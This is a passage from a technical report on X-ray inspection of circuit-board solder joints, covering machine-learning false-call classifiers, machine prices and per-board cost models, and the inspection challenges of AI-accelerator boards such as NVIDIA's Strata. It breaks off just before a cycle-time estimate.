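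With the classifier, a factory could also tighten the machine's limits. In the 2013 Flextronics test, the laminography machine found only 6 of 45 defects at limits that kept false calls below 3,000 ppm. At slightly tighter limits it found 18, but false calls rose to almost 6,900 ppm. A classifier that matched the 2020 results would cut false calls to about 2,300 ppm and keep about 16 of the 18 defects, which is still 10 more than the machine found at the looser limits. This assumes that the classifier works as well on head-in-pillow defects as on pins in holes, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

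The networks are small by today's standards, and a newer one might do better on the same images, but newer results on X-ray images of circuit boards are scarce. Jayasekara, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Anomalous Solder Joints in Multi-sliced PCB X-ray Images*, tried to catch kinds of defect missing from the training data. Their smaller network kept 85% of the defects and cleared 71% of the good joints. One of the 2022 networks kept 87% and cleared 83%, though the test data may have differed.

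*Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) reviews similar filters for other products and warns that filtering too aggressively can hide real defects. In one of its examples, the final stage of a semiconductor inspection system accepted 99.44% of the good units, but 1.8% of the units it accepted were defective.

### Keeping a classifier accurate

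The 2025 study by Pfab and Rothering is the most careful test of how such a classifier would perform in daily use. It used measurements from optical inspection, such as how far a part had shifted or rotated, and no X-ray data. The researchers decided in advance that the classifier should clear at least 40% of the false calls and at most 1% of the real defects.

The researchers built their models on the first half of the records and, as is usual, set aside a random fifth of that half for testing. Two of the models met the target on average over ten runs. They then applied these two models to the second half of the records, split into five consecutive periods. In the first period the models wrongly cleared 7% and 10% of the real defects, and over all five periods the share ranged from 5% to 15%.

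The random test did not reveal this because its training and test sets contained records from the same weeks, and the later records differed from the earlier ones. Both models still cleared about 40% to 78% of the false calls, so managers who tracked only the operators' workload would have thought the classifier was working well.

Pfab and Rothering also reviewed four earlier studies of false-call reduction and listed seven common weaknesses. None of the four published its data or code, examined whether the data changed over time, showed results from repeated runs or tried automated tools for building models. Most did not define in advance what would count as success. Two relied mainly on accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, which is a poor measure when nearly all flags are false. On the Siemens data, a program that cleared every flag would be about 99% accurate and catch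 no defects.

The seventh weakness is choosing the threshold after seeing the test results, which a factory can't do. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 73.29% has the same problem. When they chose the threshold beforehand, to give 90% recall on a separate set of boards, the same network caught only 87.5% of the defects on the test boards, though it cleared more of the good joints (82%).

The classifier is difficult to monitor because operators no longer look at the flags it clears, so nobody knows which of them were real. Pfab and Rothering suggest sending a random sample to the operators anyway, but the sample has to be large. If 1% of 100,000 flags are real, and the classifier clears 60% of the false ones and 10% of the real ones, only 100 of the 59,500 cleared flags are real defects. A 5% sample, almost 3,000 flags, would contain about five of them. If the classifier met the 1% target, the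 sample would probably contain one or none.

### Rare defects and new products

Classifiers need examples of bad joints, and a good factory produces very few. At 42 open joints per million, a factory has to build about 24 million joints, or 9,500 boards with 2,500 joints each, to collect a thousand opens. Many of these would come from the same few warped packages and look alike.

Schmidt, Thielen and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced X-Ray Inspection of Solder Joints in SMT Electronics Production*, faced this problem with images of a connector from an Omron machine. The team included staff from Siemens's plant in Amberg, where the yield was above 99.99%. They weighted the rare classes in training so that a mistake on a bad joint counted for more than one on a good joint. They also made extra images by rotating the originals, moving the joints and inserting distracting objects. Such images make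 a classifier less sensitive to the position of a joint, but they can't include a kind of defect that the factory has never recorded.

Schmidt and colleagues used the operators' verdicts as the correct answers, which is convenient because the factory already records them. But a classifier trained on these verdicts also learns the operators' mistakes, and testing it against the same verdicts counts those mistakes as correct. Siemens says its software for optical inspection, which also learns from operators' verdicts, is consistently more accurate than the operators. Showing that would take an independent check, such as a CT scan or a cut through the joint.

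New products make the shortage worse because the factory has no past flags for them. For each new connector, Schmidt and colleagues had to mark the positions and types of the joints by hand. DoNews' *从Auto到AI，X光检测走向新蓝海* (2026), a column about the Chinese X-ray machine maker Hikvision Ruiying, says manufacturers often have only one or two months between the first samples and mass production. The company's president says an entirely new kind of product usually takes thousands of images, but his company may need only a few hundred.

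Simulation is another approach. According to Evertiq's *Siemens partners with Nvidia to advance AI-powered PCB inspection* (2026), factories normally need a physical prototype before they can train optical inspection for a new product, and Siemens and Nvidia want to do more of that work virtually. An X-ray version would need realistic models of both good and bad joints, and a head-in-pillow joint can differ only very slightly from a good one.

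### What the makers claim

ViTrox sells software that makes the operator's decision automatically. ViTrox's *A.I. VVTS* (2023) explains that the user sets a confidence score above which the software decides alone. In 2024 ViTrox advertised an accuracy of "up to 95%", coverage of up to 80%, false calls below 15% and escapes below 0.1%. It did not describe the boards, the number of real defects or the test conditions.

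The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the share of flags that were real defects. On a line where 7% of flags are real, clearing every flag would be 93% accurate. "Coverage" probably means the share of flags that the software decides without an operator. If so, the software may be leaving the hardest fifth of flags to people, and the other figures may apply only to the easier flags.

The 0.1% escape figure can't sensibly be a share of all joints, because that would mean 1,000 escapes per million joints, about three times the 327 defects per million. If it is a share of the real defects, the software's miss rate is a hundredth of that of Zhang and colleagues' classifier, which misses 10% of defects at 90% recall.

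Siemens's figures for Rastatt are easier to interpret, though they also come from the seller and concern optical inspection. The software raised the share of boards that passed first time by 42%. This must be a relative increase, from 60% to about 85%, because adding 42 percentage points would give more than 100%. If all the additional boards were good, the software cleared about 65% of the false calls, close to the 2020 result on X-ray images. Siemens does not report how many faulty boards the software let through.

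Hikvision Ruiying's president told DoNews, without describing a test, that its detection rate reaches "three or four nines", or 99.9% to 99.99%. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier wrongly clears less than 0.1% of real defects, a maker would have to test it on about 3,000 of them without a miss. A factory with 327 defects per million joints and a machine that detects 90% of them would collect 3,000 defects from about 4,100 boards with 2,500 joints each. The factory would need over 30,000 boards to collect 3,000 open joints.

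## What an inspected board costs

The cost of inspecting a board includes a share of the X-ray machine's purchase price and yearly upkeep, plus the cost of its false calls. The purchase price alone is a poor guide. A $350,000 machine can cost 33 cents per board in a busy factory and about $11 in a quiet one, and on large boards the false calls can cost more than the machine.

### What buyers have paid

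Makers of inline X-ray machines rarely publish prices. Public bodies have to report what they spend, but they mostly buy for laboratories, so their purchases give only a rough idea of what a factory pays.

Two European award notices come closest to giving the price of a 2D machine. In April 2019 the German research institute IHP paid €178,683, about $200,000 at the time, for a system to test electronic assemblies, according to the Publications Office of the EU's *Germany-Frankfurt (Oder): Laboratory, optical and precision equipments (excl. glasses)* (2019). The price included delivery, installation and a day of training, and the lowest bid won. Newcastle University's *(NU/1609-6) Supply of an X-ray Inspection System for Electronics Manufacture* (2021) gives a price of £251,088 before tax, or about $345,000, including at least a year of warranty and maintenance.

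Neither notice mentions a conveyor or specifies 2D or 3D imaging. IHP's machine takes objects up to 300 mm tall, six times the height limit of ViTrox's inline machine, so it is probably an offline cabinet. Newcastle wanted its machine for a centre that builds prototypes, which has little use for inline inspection.

The best evidence for inline 3D machines is a manufacturer's cost model from 2006. *Evaluating ROI of AXI vs. AOI*, published in Circuits Assembly by the Teradyne sales manager Keith Fairchild, assumes that a 3D X-ray machine costs $110,000 a year and an optical machine $30,000. Each sum covers operation, maintenance and a fifth of the purchase price. The X-ray machine's price would therefore be $550,000 if operation and maintenance cost nothing, or about $367,000 if they cost a tenth of the price each year. US consumer prices have risen by a little over 60% since 2006, which would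 bring the higher figure to about $900,000, although electronic equipment prices often rise more slowly than other prices.

Laboratory machines can cost much more. NIST paid $759,500 for a CT system in September 2021, according to SAM Daily's *X-Ray Computed Tomography (XCT) System* (2021). In April 2026 it agreed to pay $2,050,999 for a high-resolution machine for advanced chip packages, according to BidPulsar (2026), a website that tracks US government contracts. A similar site, HigherGov (2026), lists the contract as lasting five years and eight months, so the price may include years of service.

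These websites also publish their own price estimates, which are much less reliable than the awards. BidPulsar's suggested bid range for that NIST machine was $263,959 to $312,841, less than a sixth of the actual price. Govly estimates that an offline Nordson machine for the FBI will cost $250,000 to $500,000, which sounds reasonable but is not a price anyone has paid.

| Machine | Date | Price | Kind of source |
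|---|---|---|---|
| IHP, tester for electronic assemblies | 2019 | about $200,000 | Award notice |
| Newcastle University, X-ray system for electronics | 2021 | about $345,000 | Award notice |
| 3D production machine | 2006 | $367,000 to $550,000 | Inferred from a maker's cost model |
| NIST, laboratory CT | 2021 | $759,500 | Award notice |
| NIST, high-resolution machine for chip packages | 2026 | $2,050,999 | Award notice |

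A reasonable price estimate is $200,000 to $350,000 for a 2D inline machine and $350,000 to $900,000 for a 3D one. The evidence for both ranges is thin. The first is based on two machines that were probably offline models, and the second on one seller's figure from twenty years ago, with the upper end adjusted for inflation. A quotation from a manufacturer would be better evidence.

Prices for used machines might narrow the range, but sellers often leave them out as well. CAE Online's *Used NORDSON / MATRIX / YESTECH X3 AXI #9300635 for sale* lists an inline machine built in 2015 without a price.

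Company accounts give a limited indication of how far a buyer can bargain. The Chinese maker Unicomp (日联科技) sold RMB 656 million of X-ray inspection equipment in 2024 at a gross margin of 40.95%, according to *关于2024年年度报告信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2025), its reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange. At that average margin, equipment sold for $350,000 would have cost about $207,000 to produce. These sales cover several industries, so the margin on circuit-board machines may differ.

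Buyers have had less room to bargain in 2026. The brokerage HLIB partly attributed ViTrox's strong first quarter to higher average selling prices, according to Business Today's *Upbeat On ViTrox Over Tax Incentive And AI Demand Boom* (2026). Another brokerage, Apex Securities, said tight supply gives ViTrox bargaining power over prices, according to The Star's *AI surge fuels ViTrox Corp's growth trajectory* (2026). In August, shortages of X-ray tubes and flat-panel display components were still holding back production, according to Business Today's *Upbeat On ViTrox After Record 3QFY26 Revenue Guidance* (2026). The analysts were discussing all of ViTrox's products, so it is unclear how much prices rose for X-ray machines.

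### The machine's share of the cost

The cost of inspecting one board is

cost per board = yearly machine cost / boards per year + programming / boards in the run + review labour + false repairs

yearly machine cost = price / years of use + maintenance + floor space and energy

False repairs are repairs to good joints that an operator has mistaken for bad ones. Their cost includes the labour and any good parts that the factory scraps. The formula leaves out repairs to joints that really are bad, since the factory would have to make most of those anyway after a later test.

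Fairchild's model spreads the purchase price over five years. The annual maintenance cost of 10% of the purchase price is an assumption, but service costs like this are common for complex equipment.

Floor space and energy add little to the cost of inspecting a board. Omron's brochure for the VT-X850, a high-power inline machine, lists a footprint of 1.82 by 2.5 m and a power rating of 3.6 kVA. GÖPEL electronic's X Line 3D takes up about half as much floor. An allowance of 15 m², including room for access, would cost $3,000 a year at $200 per square metre. Electricity would cost about $3,600 a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour if the machine drew 3.6 kW for 22 hours a day, 300 days a year.

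A $350,000 machine then costs about $111,600 a year, and a $900,000 machine about $276,600. The first figure is close to Fairchild's $110,000 because the $350,000 price comes from his model. Interest at 6% on half the purchase price, the average amount still invested in the machine, would add nearly a tenth to either annual cost.

If the machine tests boards for 85% of its scheduled hours, it can inspect 336,600 boards a year at one minute each, or 22,440 at 15 minutes each. The machine's share of the cost per board is:

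| Machine price | 1 minute per board | 15 minutes per board |
|---|---|---|
| $350,000 | $0.33 | $4.97 |
| $900,000 | $0.82 | $12.33 |

A $200,000 2D machine would cost about 20 cents per board at one minute each.

These figures are for a machine with a full schedule. On a single eight-hour shift, 250 days a year, the cost per board is about three times as high, ranging from $1.07 to $40. A factory that makes only 10,000 boards a year would pay about $11 per board for the cheaper machine and $27 for the more expensive one. At that volume, inspection time per board, whether one minute or 15, barely affects the cost, because the machine is idle part of the time either way. A faster machine saves money only if the factory has more boards to inspect or would otherwise need a second machine.

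Factories normally X-ray each board only once. Fairchild explains that they do not X-ray boards again after repair because hand-soldered joints look too different from oven-soldered ones for the software to judge reliably.

### Programming, review and false repairs

Every new type of board needs an inspection program. A program typically takes four hours to a day and a half to develop, according to ViTrox's specification for one of its inline machines, reproduced in EMIN.ASIA's *Vitrox V810Ai QX1 Smart 3D AXI System*. At $60 an hour, that costs $240 to $720. In a run of 50 boards, it adds $4.80 to $14.40 per board, more than the machine itself costs per board in most of the examples above. In a run of 10,000, it adds 2 to 7 cents per board.

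In *Can AXI Meet Zero Defect Quality Standards?*, Neubrand recommends using the board's design files to create inspection programs on a separate computer. The machine can keep working while a program is being written, and several compatible machines can share one program. Neubrand worked for a maker of X-ray machines and gives no figures for the time saved.

The first version of a program usually needs revision, because good limits take time to work out and, as Mendez and colleagues found, new users often set them badly. A week of an engineer's work would add $2,400 to the cost of the program, or $2.40 per board in a run of 1,000. That may well be worth paying, because a bad program costs money on every board.

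To compare these costs with the machine's, take a small board with 2,500 joints that takes one minute to inspect and a large one with 15,000 joints that takes 15 minutes. At the average defect rate in Oresjo's study, a machine that detects 90% of defects flags about 0.7 real defects on the small board and 4.4 on the large one. At a false-call rate of 500 ppm, it also raises 1.25 false flags on the small board and 7.5 on the large one. If each flag takes five seconds to review and an operator costs $30 an hour, review costs 8 cents for the small board and 50 cents for the large one.

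This assumes the operator has other work between boards. The large board takes only about a minute to review, and one arrives roughly every 18 minutes, including stoppages. An operator who did nothing else would cost almost $9 per board.

False repairs can cost far more than the review itself. Fairchild assumes that operators mistake 2% of false calls for real defects. At 500 ppm, that means 0.025 false repairs per small board and 0.15 per large one. If each repair costs $20 in labour and parts, the factory pays 50 cents per small board and $3 per large one.

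With the program's cost of $720 spread over a run of 1,000 boards, the totals are:

| Cost per board | 1 min, $350,000 machine | 1 min, $900,000 machine | 15 min, $350,000 machine | 15 min, $900,000 machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | $0.33 | $0.82 | $4.97 | $12.33 |
| Programming | $0.72 | $0.72 | $0.72 | $0.72 |
| Review | $0.08 | $0.08 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| False repairs | $0.50 | $0.50 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
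| Total at 500 ppm | $1.63 | $2.12 | $9.19 | $16.55 |
| Total at 4,000 ppm | $5.50 | $5.99 | $32.37 | $39.73 |

Raising the false-call rate from 500 to 4,000 ppm adds $23 to the cost of inspecting the large board, while buying the more expensive machine adds only $7. The $20 cost of a false repair is a guess, but the false-call rate affects this board's inspection cost more than the machine's price does as long as a false repair costs more than about $5.

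The share of false calls that lead to a repair is just as uncertain. Fairchild mentions studies in which operators in high-volume factories misjudged up to 50% of false calls, and cites a 2001 paper by Mendez. At that rate, even a machine with 500 ppm of false calls would cause almost four false repairs per large board, at a cost of $75.

### Teradyne's model

The formula leaves out what inspection saves. When X-rays catch a defect, the factory doesn't have to track it down in electrical tests or repair it after the product has failed at a customer's site. Groome's article on adding X-rays to a test process includes both costs and savings in a model of a low-volume factory in North America or Europe.

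SMT007 Magazine's website dates Groome's article to 31 December 1969, which American computers often show when a date is missing. Groome's article most likely appeared between late February and late April 2007, because newer articles on the site have lower numbers and this one is number 45238. The magazine's *Test and Inspection Major Focus at APEX* (2007) is number 45361 and dated 22 February, while its *SMT/Hybrid/Packaging Highlights* (2007) is number 45177 and dated 26 April. *Inspection System Debuts via Satellite* (2007), number 45071, fits the same pattern with a date of 7 June.

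Groome had an interest in the result. A Teradyne announcement identifies him as manager of the company's X-ray products group and quotes him promoting ClearVue, its tomosynthesis technology. Evertiq reports that Teradyne introduced ClearVue in March 2005 and had sold machines with it in Asia, Europe and North America by early 2006. The model compares this technology with laminography, the method used in Agilent's 5DX. Agilent (2007) called the 5DX the de facto standard for 3D X-ray inspection, with more than 800 machines installed.

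The factory in the model makes 10,000 boards a year. Each board is worth $5,000 and has 2,000 components and 15,000 joints. At 235 bad joints per million, a board has 3.525 soldering defects on average. Faulty components add another 0.32, for a total of about 3.85 defects per board.

Without X-rays, the factory relies on four electrical stages: in-circuit test, functional test, a stress test under harsh conditions, and a test of the complete system. In-circuit test can reach 80% of the board, the next two stages 50% each, and the system test 25%. Groome multiplies the share of the board that each stage can reach by the share of defects it detects there. Earlier inspection can save money mainly because finding and repairing a defect costs more at each successive stage.

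Each repair attempt succeeds 85% of the time, and the factory scraps a board after five failed attempts. The chance of five failures is 0.15⁵, or 0.0076%. Even if all 38,450 defects a year carried that risk, the factory would scrap only about three boards a year, worth $15,000 in total, so scrap costs little despite the boards' high value.

| | Without X-rays | Laminography, 4,000 ppm | Tomosynthesis, 500 ppm |
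|---|---|---|---|
| False calls per board | none | 60 | 7.5 |
| Real defects flagged per board | none | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| Defects reaching in-circuit test, per board | 3.85 | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| Yearly cost | $588,969 | $726,153 | $491,024 |
| Cost per board | $58.90 | $72.62 | $49.10 |

The laminography machine adds $137,184 a year to costs, while the tomosynthesis machine saves about $98,000. Both flag the same number of real defects, so the difference comes entirely from false calls and how operators handle them.

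Groome argues that operators make more mistakes when they have more flags to check, and the size of the effect he assumed can be worked out from the model's figures. Each machine misses about 0.43 of the 3.85 defects on a board. With the tomosynthesis machine, operators check about 11 flags per board and 0.77 defects reach in-circuit test, so they must have wrongly passed 0.34, or 10% of the real defects the machine flagged. With the laminography machine, they check about 63 flags per board and must have wrongly passed 0.85 defects, or 25%.

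Operators also repair more good joints with the laminography machine. Groome writes that they mistake "3 ppm" of its false calls for real defects, but this is probably an error. The machine makes 600,000 false calls a year, so 3 ppm would lead to about two unnecessary repairs, far too few to affect the cost. At 3%, there would be 18,000. The tomosynthesis machine makes 75,000 false calls a year, and if operators mistake 2% of them for real defects, as in Fairchild's model, they make only 1,500 unnecessary repairs.

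The two machines' yearly costs differ by $235,129. If 16,500 extra false repairs caused the whole difference, each would cost about $14, which is plausible for a small component and some labour.

### What holds up without the sales pitch

Groome's basic point is that false calls can cost more than X-ray inspection saves. This follows from the number of flags and the cost of handling them, regardless of which machine he was selling. In his model, the extra 52.5 false calls per board cost $23.51, or about 45 cents each. The formula above gives $23.18 for the same increase. The agreement is partly luck, because the formula uses a guess of $20 per false repair and leaves out the extra defects that operators let through.

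The claim that operators pass 25% of real defects is much less certain. Groome gives no measurements to support it, and the operator test by Mendez and colleagues, which had no comparison group, can't confirm it.

The claim that laminography loses money and tomosynthesis saves it is weaker, because it depends on the false-call rates Groome chose. If costs rise linearly with false calls between his two cases, X-ray inspection breaks even at about 29 false calls per board, or almost 2,000 ppm. The contract manufacturer in Mendez and colleagues' paper reduced the false-call rate of its laminography machines to an average of 2,500 ppm, at which laminography would lose about $36,000 a year in Groome's model. On one board type the rate fell to 600 ppm, at which laminography would save about $91,000 a year, nearly as much as Teradyne's machine.

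Tomosynthesis machines can make more false calls than Groome assumed, and they mostly did in the 2013 Flextronics test of head-in-pillow detection, reprinted in SMT Magazine's *SMT-May2014* (2014). Better limits reduced one machine's false calls without a hardware change.

The model may overestimate how many defects laminography detects. It assumes that both types of machine flag about 89% of all defects on the board, but in the Flextronics test the laminography machine missed far more defects than the tomosynthesis machines. A factory worried about head-in-pillow therefore had a good reason to prefer tomosynthesis, though a different one from Groome's.

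The cost of field failures could change the result for either machine. Groome calculates that the defects left after all tests should cause about $100 million in failures and returns, twice the value of the factory's output. He says the real cost is much lower because many defects are in unused parts or redundant connections and never cause a failure. His total cost without X-rays is under $600,000, so it must include less than 0.6% of the $100 million.

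The result depends heavily on that percentage. If another 0.3% of the $100 million, or $300,000 a year, became real costs and X-ray inspection prevented half of them, the laminography machine would save about $13,000 a year instead of losing $137,184. A factory could justify either machine if failures badly hurt its customers, but might justify neither if its products are cheap to replace.

The saving of $98,000 is also doubtful because Groome does not say whether it includes the cost of the machine. The costs he lists are verification, repair, scrap, retesting and field failures. If the machine is not included and costs $110,000 a year, as Fairchild assumed a few months earlier, the saving becomes a loss of about $12,000. The factory would need to make about 11,200 boards a year to break even, or about 28,000 with a $900,000 machine.

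Fairchild's own model includes the cost of the machine, and X-ray inspection still saves the most. Circuits Assembly's archive dates the model to 12 September 2006. It describes a medium-volume factory that would spend $1,311,567 a year on testing, repairs and field failures with electrical tests alone. Adding optical inspection saves $310,587, and adding X-ray inspection instead saves $440,105. However, Fairchild also gives $623,627 in X-ray costs and $1,092,820 in savings at later stages, which would leave a net saving of $469,193 rather than $440,105.

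The machine's $110,000 purchase price is again a small share of those X-ray costs, at 18%. The rest goes on programming, false calls, and checking and repairing real defects.

Fairchild also tried the model on simpler and more complex boards. X-ray inspection saves $228,015 a year more than optical inspection on a board with 6,000 joints, 1,800 of them hidden beneath packages. The advantage falls to $57,590 on a board with 1,000 joints, 500 of them hidden. X-ray inspection should be worth more on boards with many hidden joints, regardless of who sells the machine. The sums are less convincing, because Fairchild assumes that optical inspection makes far more false calls than X-ray inspection. A factory with a badly programmed X-ray machine could find the opposite.

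## What changes when the board carries AI accelerators

AI accelerators are chips built to train and run AI models, and most are graphics processors (GPUs). The boards that carry them have thousands of hidden joints under each large package, and the copper that carries power to the chips and heat away from them also blocks X-rays. How much the joints and copper slow inspection depends partly on dimensions that chip makers do not publish, so some of the figures below are estimates.

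### The boards

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack that works as a single computer. NVIDIA lists it as available now, with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, which are general-purpose processors. According to SemiAnalysis' *VR NVL72 BoM + Power*, each rack has 36 main boards, called Strata, and each board carries two GPUs and one CPU.

NVIDIA counts 30 chips on each Strata board, housed in two GPU packages and one CPU package. *Vera Rubin*, a teardown from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), describes a GPU package with two very large processor chips, two smaller communication chips and eight stacks of memory. Counting each stack as one chip, the two GPU packages hold 24 chips, which leaves six for the CPU package. The board also has eight sockets for memory modules and rows of Paladin HD2 connectors. It draws about 4,800 W, compared with 3,000 W for its predecessor.

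In the previous generation, cables inside the trays were a major cause of assembly failures. NVIDIA replaced them with more boards and connectors, so some faults that used to occur in cables can now occur where X-rays can show them. There is also more to inspect. Chu and colleagues estimate that a rack has about 2.3 times as much high-grade circuit board by area as its predecessor. Each of the 18 compute trays holds two Strata boards and eight smaller modules, and each of the nine switch trays holds a switch board and a management module, for a total of 198 modules per rack, not counting the power supplies.

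NVIDIA also sells accelerators in an older format, HGX, which puts eight GPUs on one baseboard. *HGX Form Factor Specification* (Norton and Ober, 2022) gives full dimensions for the version with Hopper GPUs. The GPUs sit on separate modules, each held down by four screws, so a factory can X-ray the modules and the baseboard separately before assembling them. NVIDIA also offers Rubin GPUs in this format, but the 2022 dimensions may not apply exactly to that version.

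Several other companies use a common module format. The Open Compute Project's *OAI-OAM Base Specification*, whose contributors include AMD, Intel and Meta, sets the module's size at 102 by 170 mm, with the accelerator on top and two connectors underneath. It limits the force needed to plug in each connector to 344 N, at 0.5 N per pin, which implies 688 pins per connector.

NVIDIA does not list the size of the Strata board, but the rack limits it. Two boards sit side by side in a 19-inch rack, which has about 450 mm between its posts, so each can be at most about 220 mm wide. The boards take up the back half of the tray. The previous generation's rack is 1,068 mm deep, according to *Case Study*, a set of NVIDIA slides (Norton, 2025), and the cabling and coolant pipes behind the trays take up some of that depth. A board length of 300 to 400 mm is therefore plausible.

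| | Strata board | HGX baseboard, Hopper version |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 2 GPUs, 1 CPU | 8 GPUs on modules, 4 switch chips |
| Length and width | about 350 × 220 mm (estimate) | 553 × 416 mm |
| Height | about 4 mm, bare board (estimate) | 153.2 mm with heat sinks |
| Weight | about 1 kg, bare board (estimate) | 31.8 kg with heat sinks |
| Copper layers | 24 to 32 (estimate) | 16 to 20 (estimate) |
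| Solder balls per GPU package | 4,900 to 8,100 (estimate) | Not given |
| Power | about 4,800 W | up to 6,860 W |

The blog of NextPCB, a board manufacturer, gives 16 to 20 layers for boards with NVIDIA's H100 (a Hopper GPU) and 24 to 32 or more for boards with the newer B200. Strata may have more, since Chu and colleagues report that it has more layers than its predecessor. Published counts for other Rubin boards differ. TrendForce's *Rubin’s Cableless Architecture and ASIC High-Layer HDI Designs* (2025) gives 24 layers for the switch board, while Chu and colleagues gave 32 three months later. TrendForce also gives up to 104 layers for the midplane, which joins the front and back of the tray, and for the network boards.

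The number of solder balls is the roughest estimate in the table. It is based on a GPU package 70 to 90 mm wide, with a full grid of balls 1 mm apart. If the CPU package is 60 to 70 mm wide, the three packages together have about 13,000 to 21,000 balls. At a false-call rate of 500 ppm, these balls alone would cause 7 to 11 false calls per board.

### Copper in the way

Most of the layers that NVIDIA added to the Strata board carry power, and Chu and colleagues describe their copper as much thicker than that in the signal layers. Suppose the board has 30 copper layers, ten of them 70 µm thick and the rest 18 µm. If every layer were solid, the copper would total about 1 mm. That copper and 4 mm of glass would let through about 19% of a 60 keV beam. An ordinary board 1.6 mm thick, with eight layers of 35 µm copper, lets through about 62%. The machine would have to expose each image of the accelerator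 board about three times as long to collect the same number of X-rays.

The GPU package adds more metal in its lid, which spreads heat and helps keep the package flat. If the lid is 2 mm of copper, the beam has to cross about 3 mm of copper in total, and less than 2% gets through at 60 keV.

More energetic X-rays help, but they reduce contrast. At 100 keV, about 29% of the beam gets through the same 3 mm of copper, based on NIST's coefficients. The solder also absorbs less, so a void 0.1 mm deep makes the image of a ball only about 13% brighter, compared with about 58% at 60 keV. Higher energy is still worthwhile under a lid, because roughly 100 times as many X-rays reach the detector through the copper and the ball. This reduces random noise about tenfold, while contrast falls by a factor of four to five.

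The cold plate, a metal block with coolant running through it, is a bigger obstacle. In the previous generation, workers fitted cold plates during final assembly of the tray. On Strata, a single cold-plate module covers the entire board, and the factory attaches it right after assembling the board, so X-ray inspection has to happen before then. If the plate added 5 mm of solid copper, only about 4% of a 100 keV beam would get through the plate, lid and board together, and exposures would have to be about eight times as long as without the plate.

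The plate's structure would also appear in the image. Its coolant channels over the GPUs are 100 µm apart, far enough apart to appear as stripes at 10 or 20 µm per pixel. A layer of liquid metal between the plate and the lid contains indium, which absorbs X-rays about as strongly as solder does. In a vertical view, uneven patches of this layer could look like differences in the joints below. Getting a clear image of the joints on a delivered board will probably require removing the plate.

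### Large packages with solder inside

Large packages bend more easily in the oven, which makes head-in-pillow defects more likely and harder to find. If a package bends by 0.15 mm between its centre and its corners, and the voxels are 20 µm high, the surface where the balls meet the solder spans seven or eight image layers. The software therefore has to find the right height for each ball, or at least for each part of the package.

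NVIDIA has tried to reduce the bending. According to Chu and colleagues, the Rubin package has a two-part lid and an added stiffener, whereas the previous Blackwell packages had only a lid. This should prevent some bad joints, but it puts more metal in the X-ray beam.

The package also has its own solder joints. Small solder bumps connect the chips to an interposer, a thin layer that carries signals between them, and slightly larger bumps connect the interposer to the base of the package. Semiconductor Digest reports that Blackwell was the first GPU to use a version of this construction with small silicon bridges between the chips. X-rays pass through the silicon easily, but the solder bumps absorb more of them. A bump 0.1 mm tall adds as much solder to a vertical ray's path as a void 0.1 mm deep removes, so a void directly below a bump can disappear from a 2D image.

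Tilting the view moves some bumps out of the way, but there are so many that others take their place. A 3D method works better because it blurs the bumps, although the blur lowers the contrast.

### Connectors and weight

Press-fit connectors use no solder. A press pushes their pins into metal-lined holes in the board, and the usual concern is that some pins have bent or missed their holes. The eight data connectors on the HGX baseboard have a total of 944 contacts, and each Paladin HD2 connector on the Rubin switch boards carries 72 pairs of signal wires.

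A connector pin that runs through a 4 mm board is nearly opaque when viewed from above at 60 keV. In a view slanted at 40 degrees, its shadow is about 3.4 mm long and can fall across several neighbouring pins or nearby solder joints. Inspecting the board before the connectors go in avoids the shadows but leaves the pins unchecked unless the board goes through the machine again.

Weight is a problem mainly for finished assemblies. A bare HGX baseboard would weigh about 3 or 4 kg if it were 4 mm thick, so most of the assembly's 31.8 kg comes from the heat sinks and modules. With its heat sinks on, the assembly is also about three times as tall as the 50 mm that many inline machines allow. A Strata board with its cold plate could pass through such a machine because it has to fit into a tray about 44 mm high, but the copper would degrade its X-ray image.

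### What machine makers offer

Several makers sell inline machines large enough for accelerator boards:

| Machine | Largest board | Weight limit |
|---|---|---|
| ViTrox V810i, largest version | 1,320 × 1,320 mm | 25 kg |
| ViTrox V810i S2 XLT | 965 × 660 mm | Not given |
| TRI TR7600TL SIII | 1,200 × 660 mm | Not given |
| TRI TR7600 SIII Plus | 800 × 350 mm | 12 kg |
| Viscom iX7059 XL | 1,400 mm long | 15 kg |

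The figures come from the manufacturers. ViTrox gives the first size in inches, as 52 by 52, and its *Emerging Machine Vision Technologies* gives the second. The Taiwanese company Test Research (TRI) supplied the third to Circuits Assembly and published the fourth in an announcement. Viscom's *iX7059 PCB Inspection* gives the last.

A Strata board of the estimated size would fit in any of these machines. The HGX baseboard is too wide for the TR7600 SIII Plus, and with all its heat sinks it also exceeds every weight limit stated in the table. Viscom sells a heavy-duty version that carries up to 40 kg and has a 130 or 160 kV X-ray tube, according to DirectIndustry. Another model, for finished devices, takes up to 200 kg, but Viscom's *iX7059 Device Inspection* lists only 50 mm of clearance above the conveyor.

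Makers' claims about image quality are much harder for a buyer to check than size and weight limits. ViTrox advertises a reconstruction method for "heavily shaded components" and lists ExaMAX and Paladin HD connectors, the families used on the HGX and Rubin boards, among those its machines can inspect. It gives no rate of missed defects or false calls for them. Motion and Mechatronics' *How to Achieve Next-Level Clarity for Complex GenAI Server Boards* (2025) promotes Omron's VT-X750 for generative-AI servers and says it finds bent press-fit pins that 2D machines miss. The claim is plausible given how the pins overlap, but the article is sales copy and contains no measurements. Its advice to use high voltage and several angles agrees with the absorption figures above.

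There is less evidence about what contract manufacturers are buying. In SMT007 Magazine (2025), Omron's Nick Fieldhouse says that generative-AI server boards are forcing many of them to replace 2D and 2.5D machines with 3D CT, and that demand is growing because the manufacturers' customers require 100% inspection coverage. Fieldhouse sells 3D CT machines and names no buyers. If he is right about the coverage requirement, a contract manufacturer may have to X-ray every board, whatever the inspection costs.

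The purchases that machine makers name give little evidence about AI boards. ViTrox's customer stories include the network-equipment maker CommScope, which installed a large-board machine in 2020, and NEOTech, which bought two machines in 2021 for a plant that builds military electronics. Industrial News' *Datest Unveils Viscom iX7059 XL 3D CT AXI System* reports a more relevant purchase of a large-board machine, but Datest is a test-service company and does not run a volume production line. Brokers tied ViTrox's growth in 2026 to demand for AI hardware, though its sales also include optical machines.

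### Time for one board

No maker or user has published an inspection time for a Strata board, but the cycle-time formula gives a rough estimate. It needs these assumptions:

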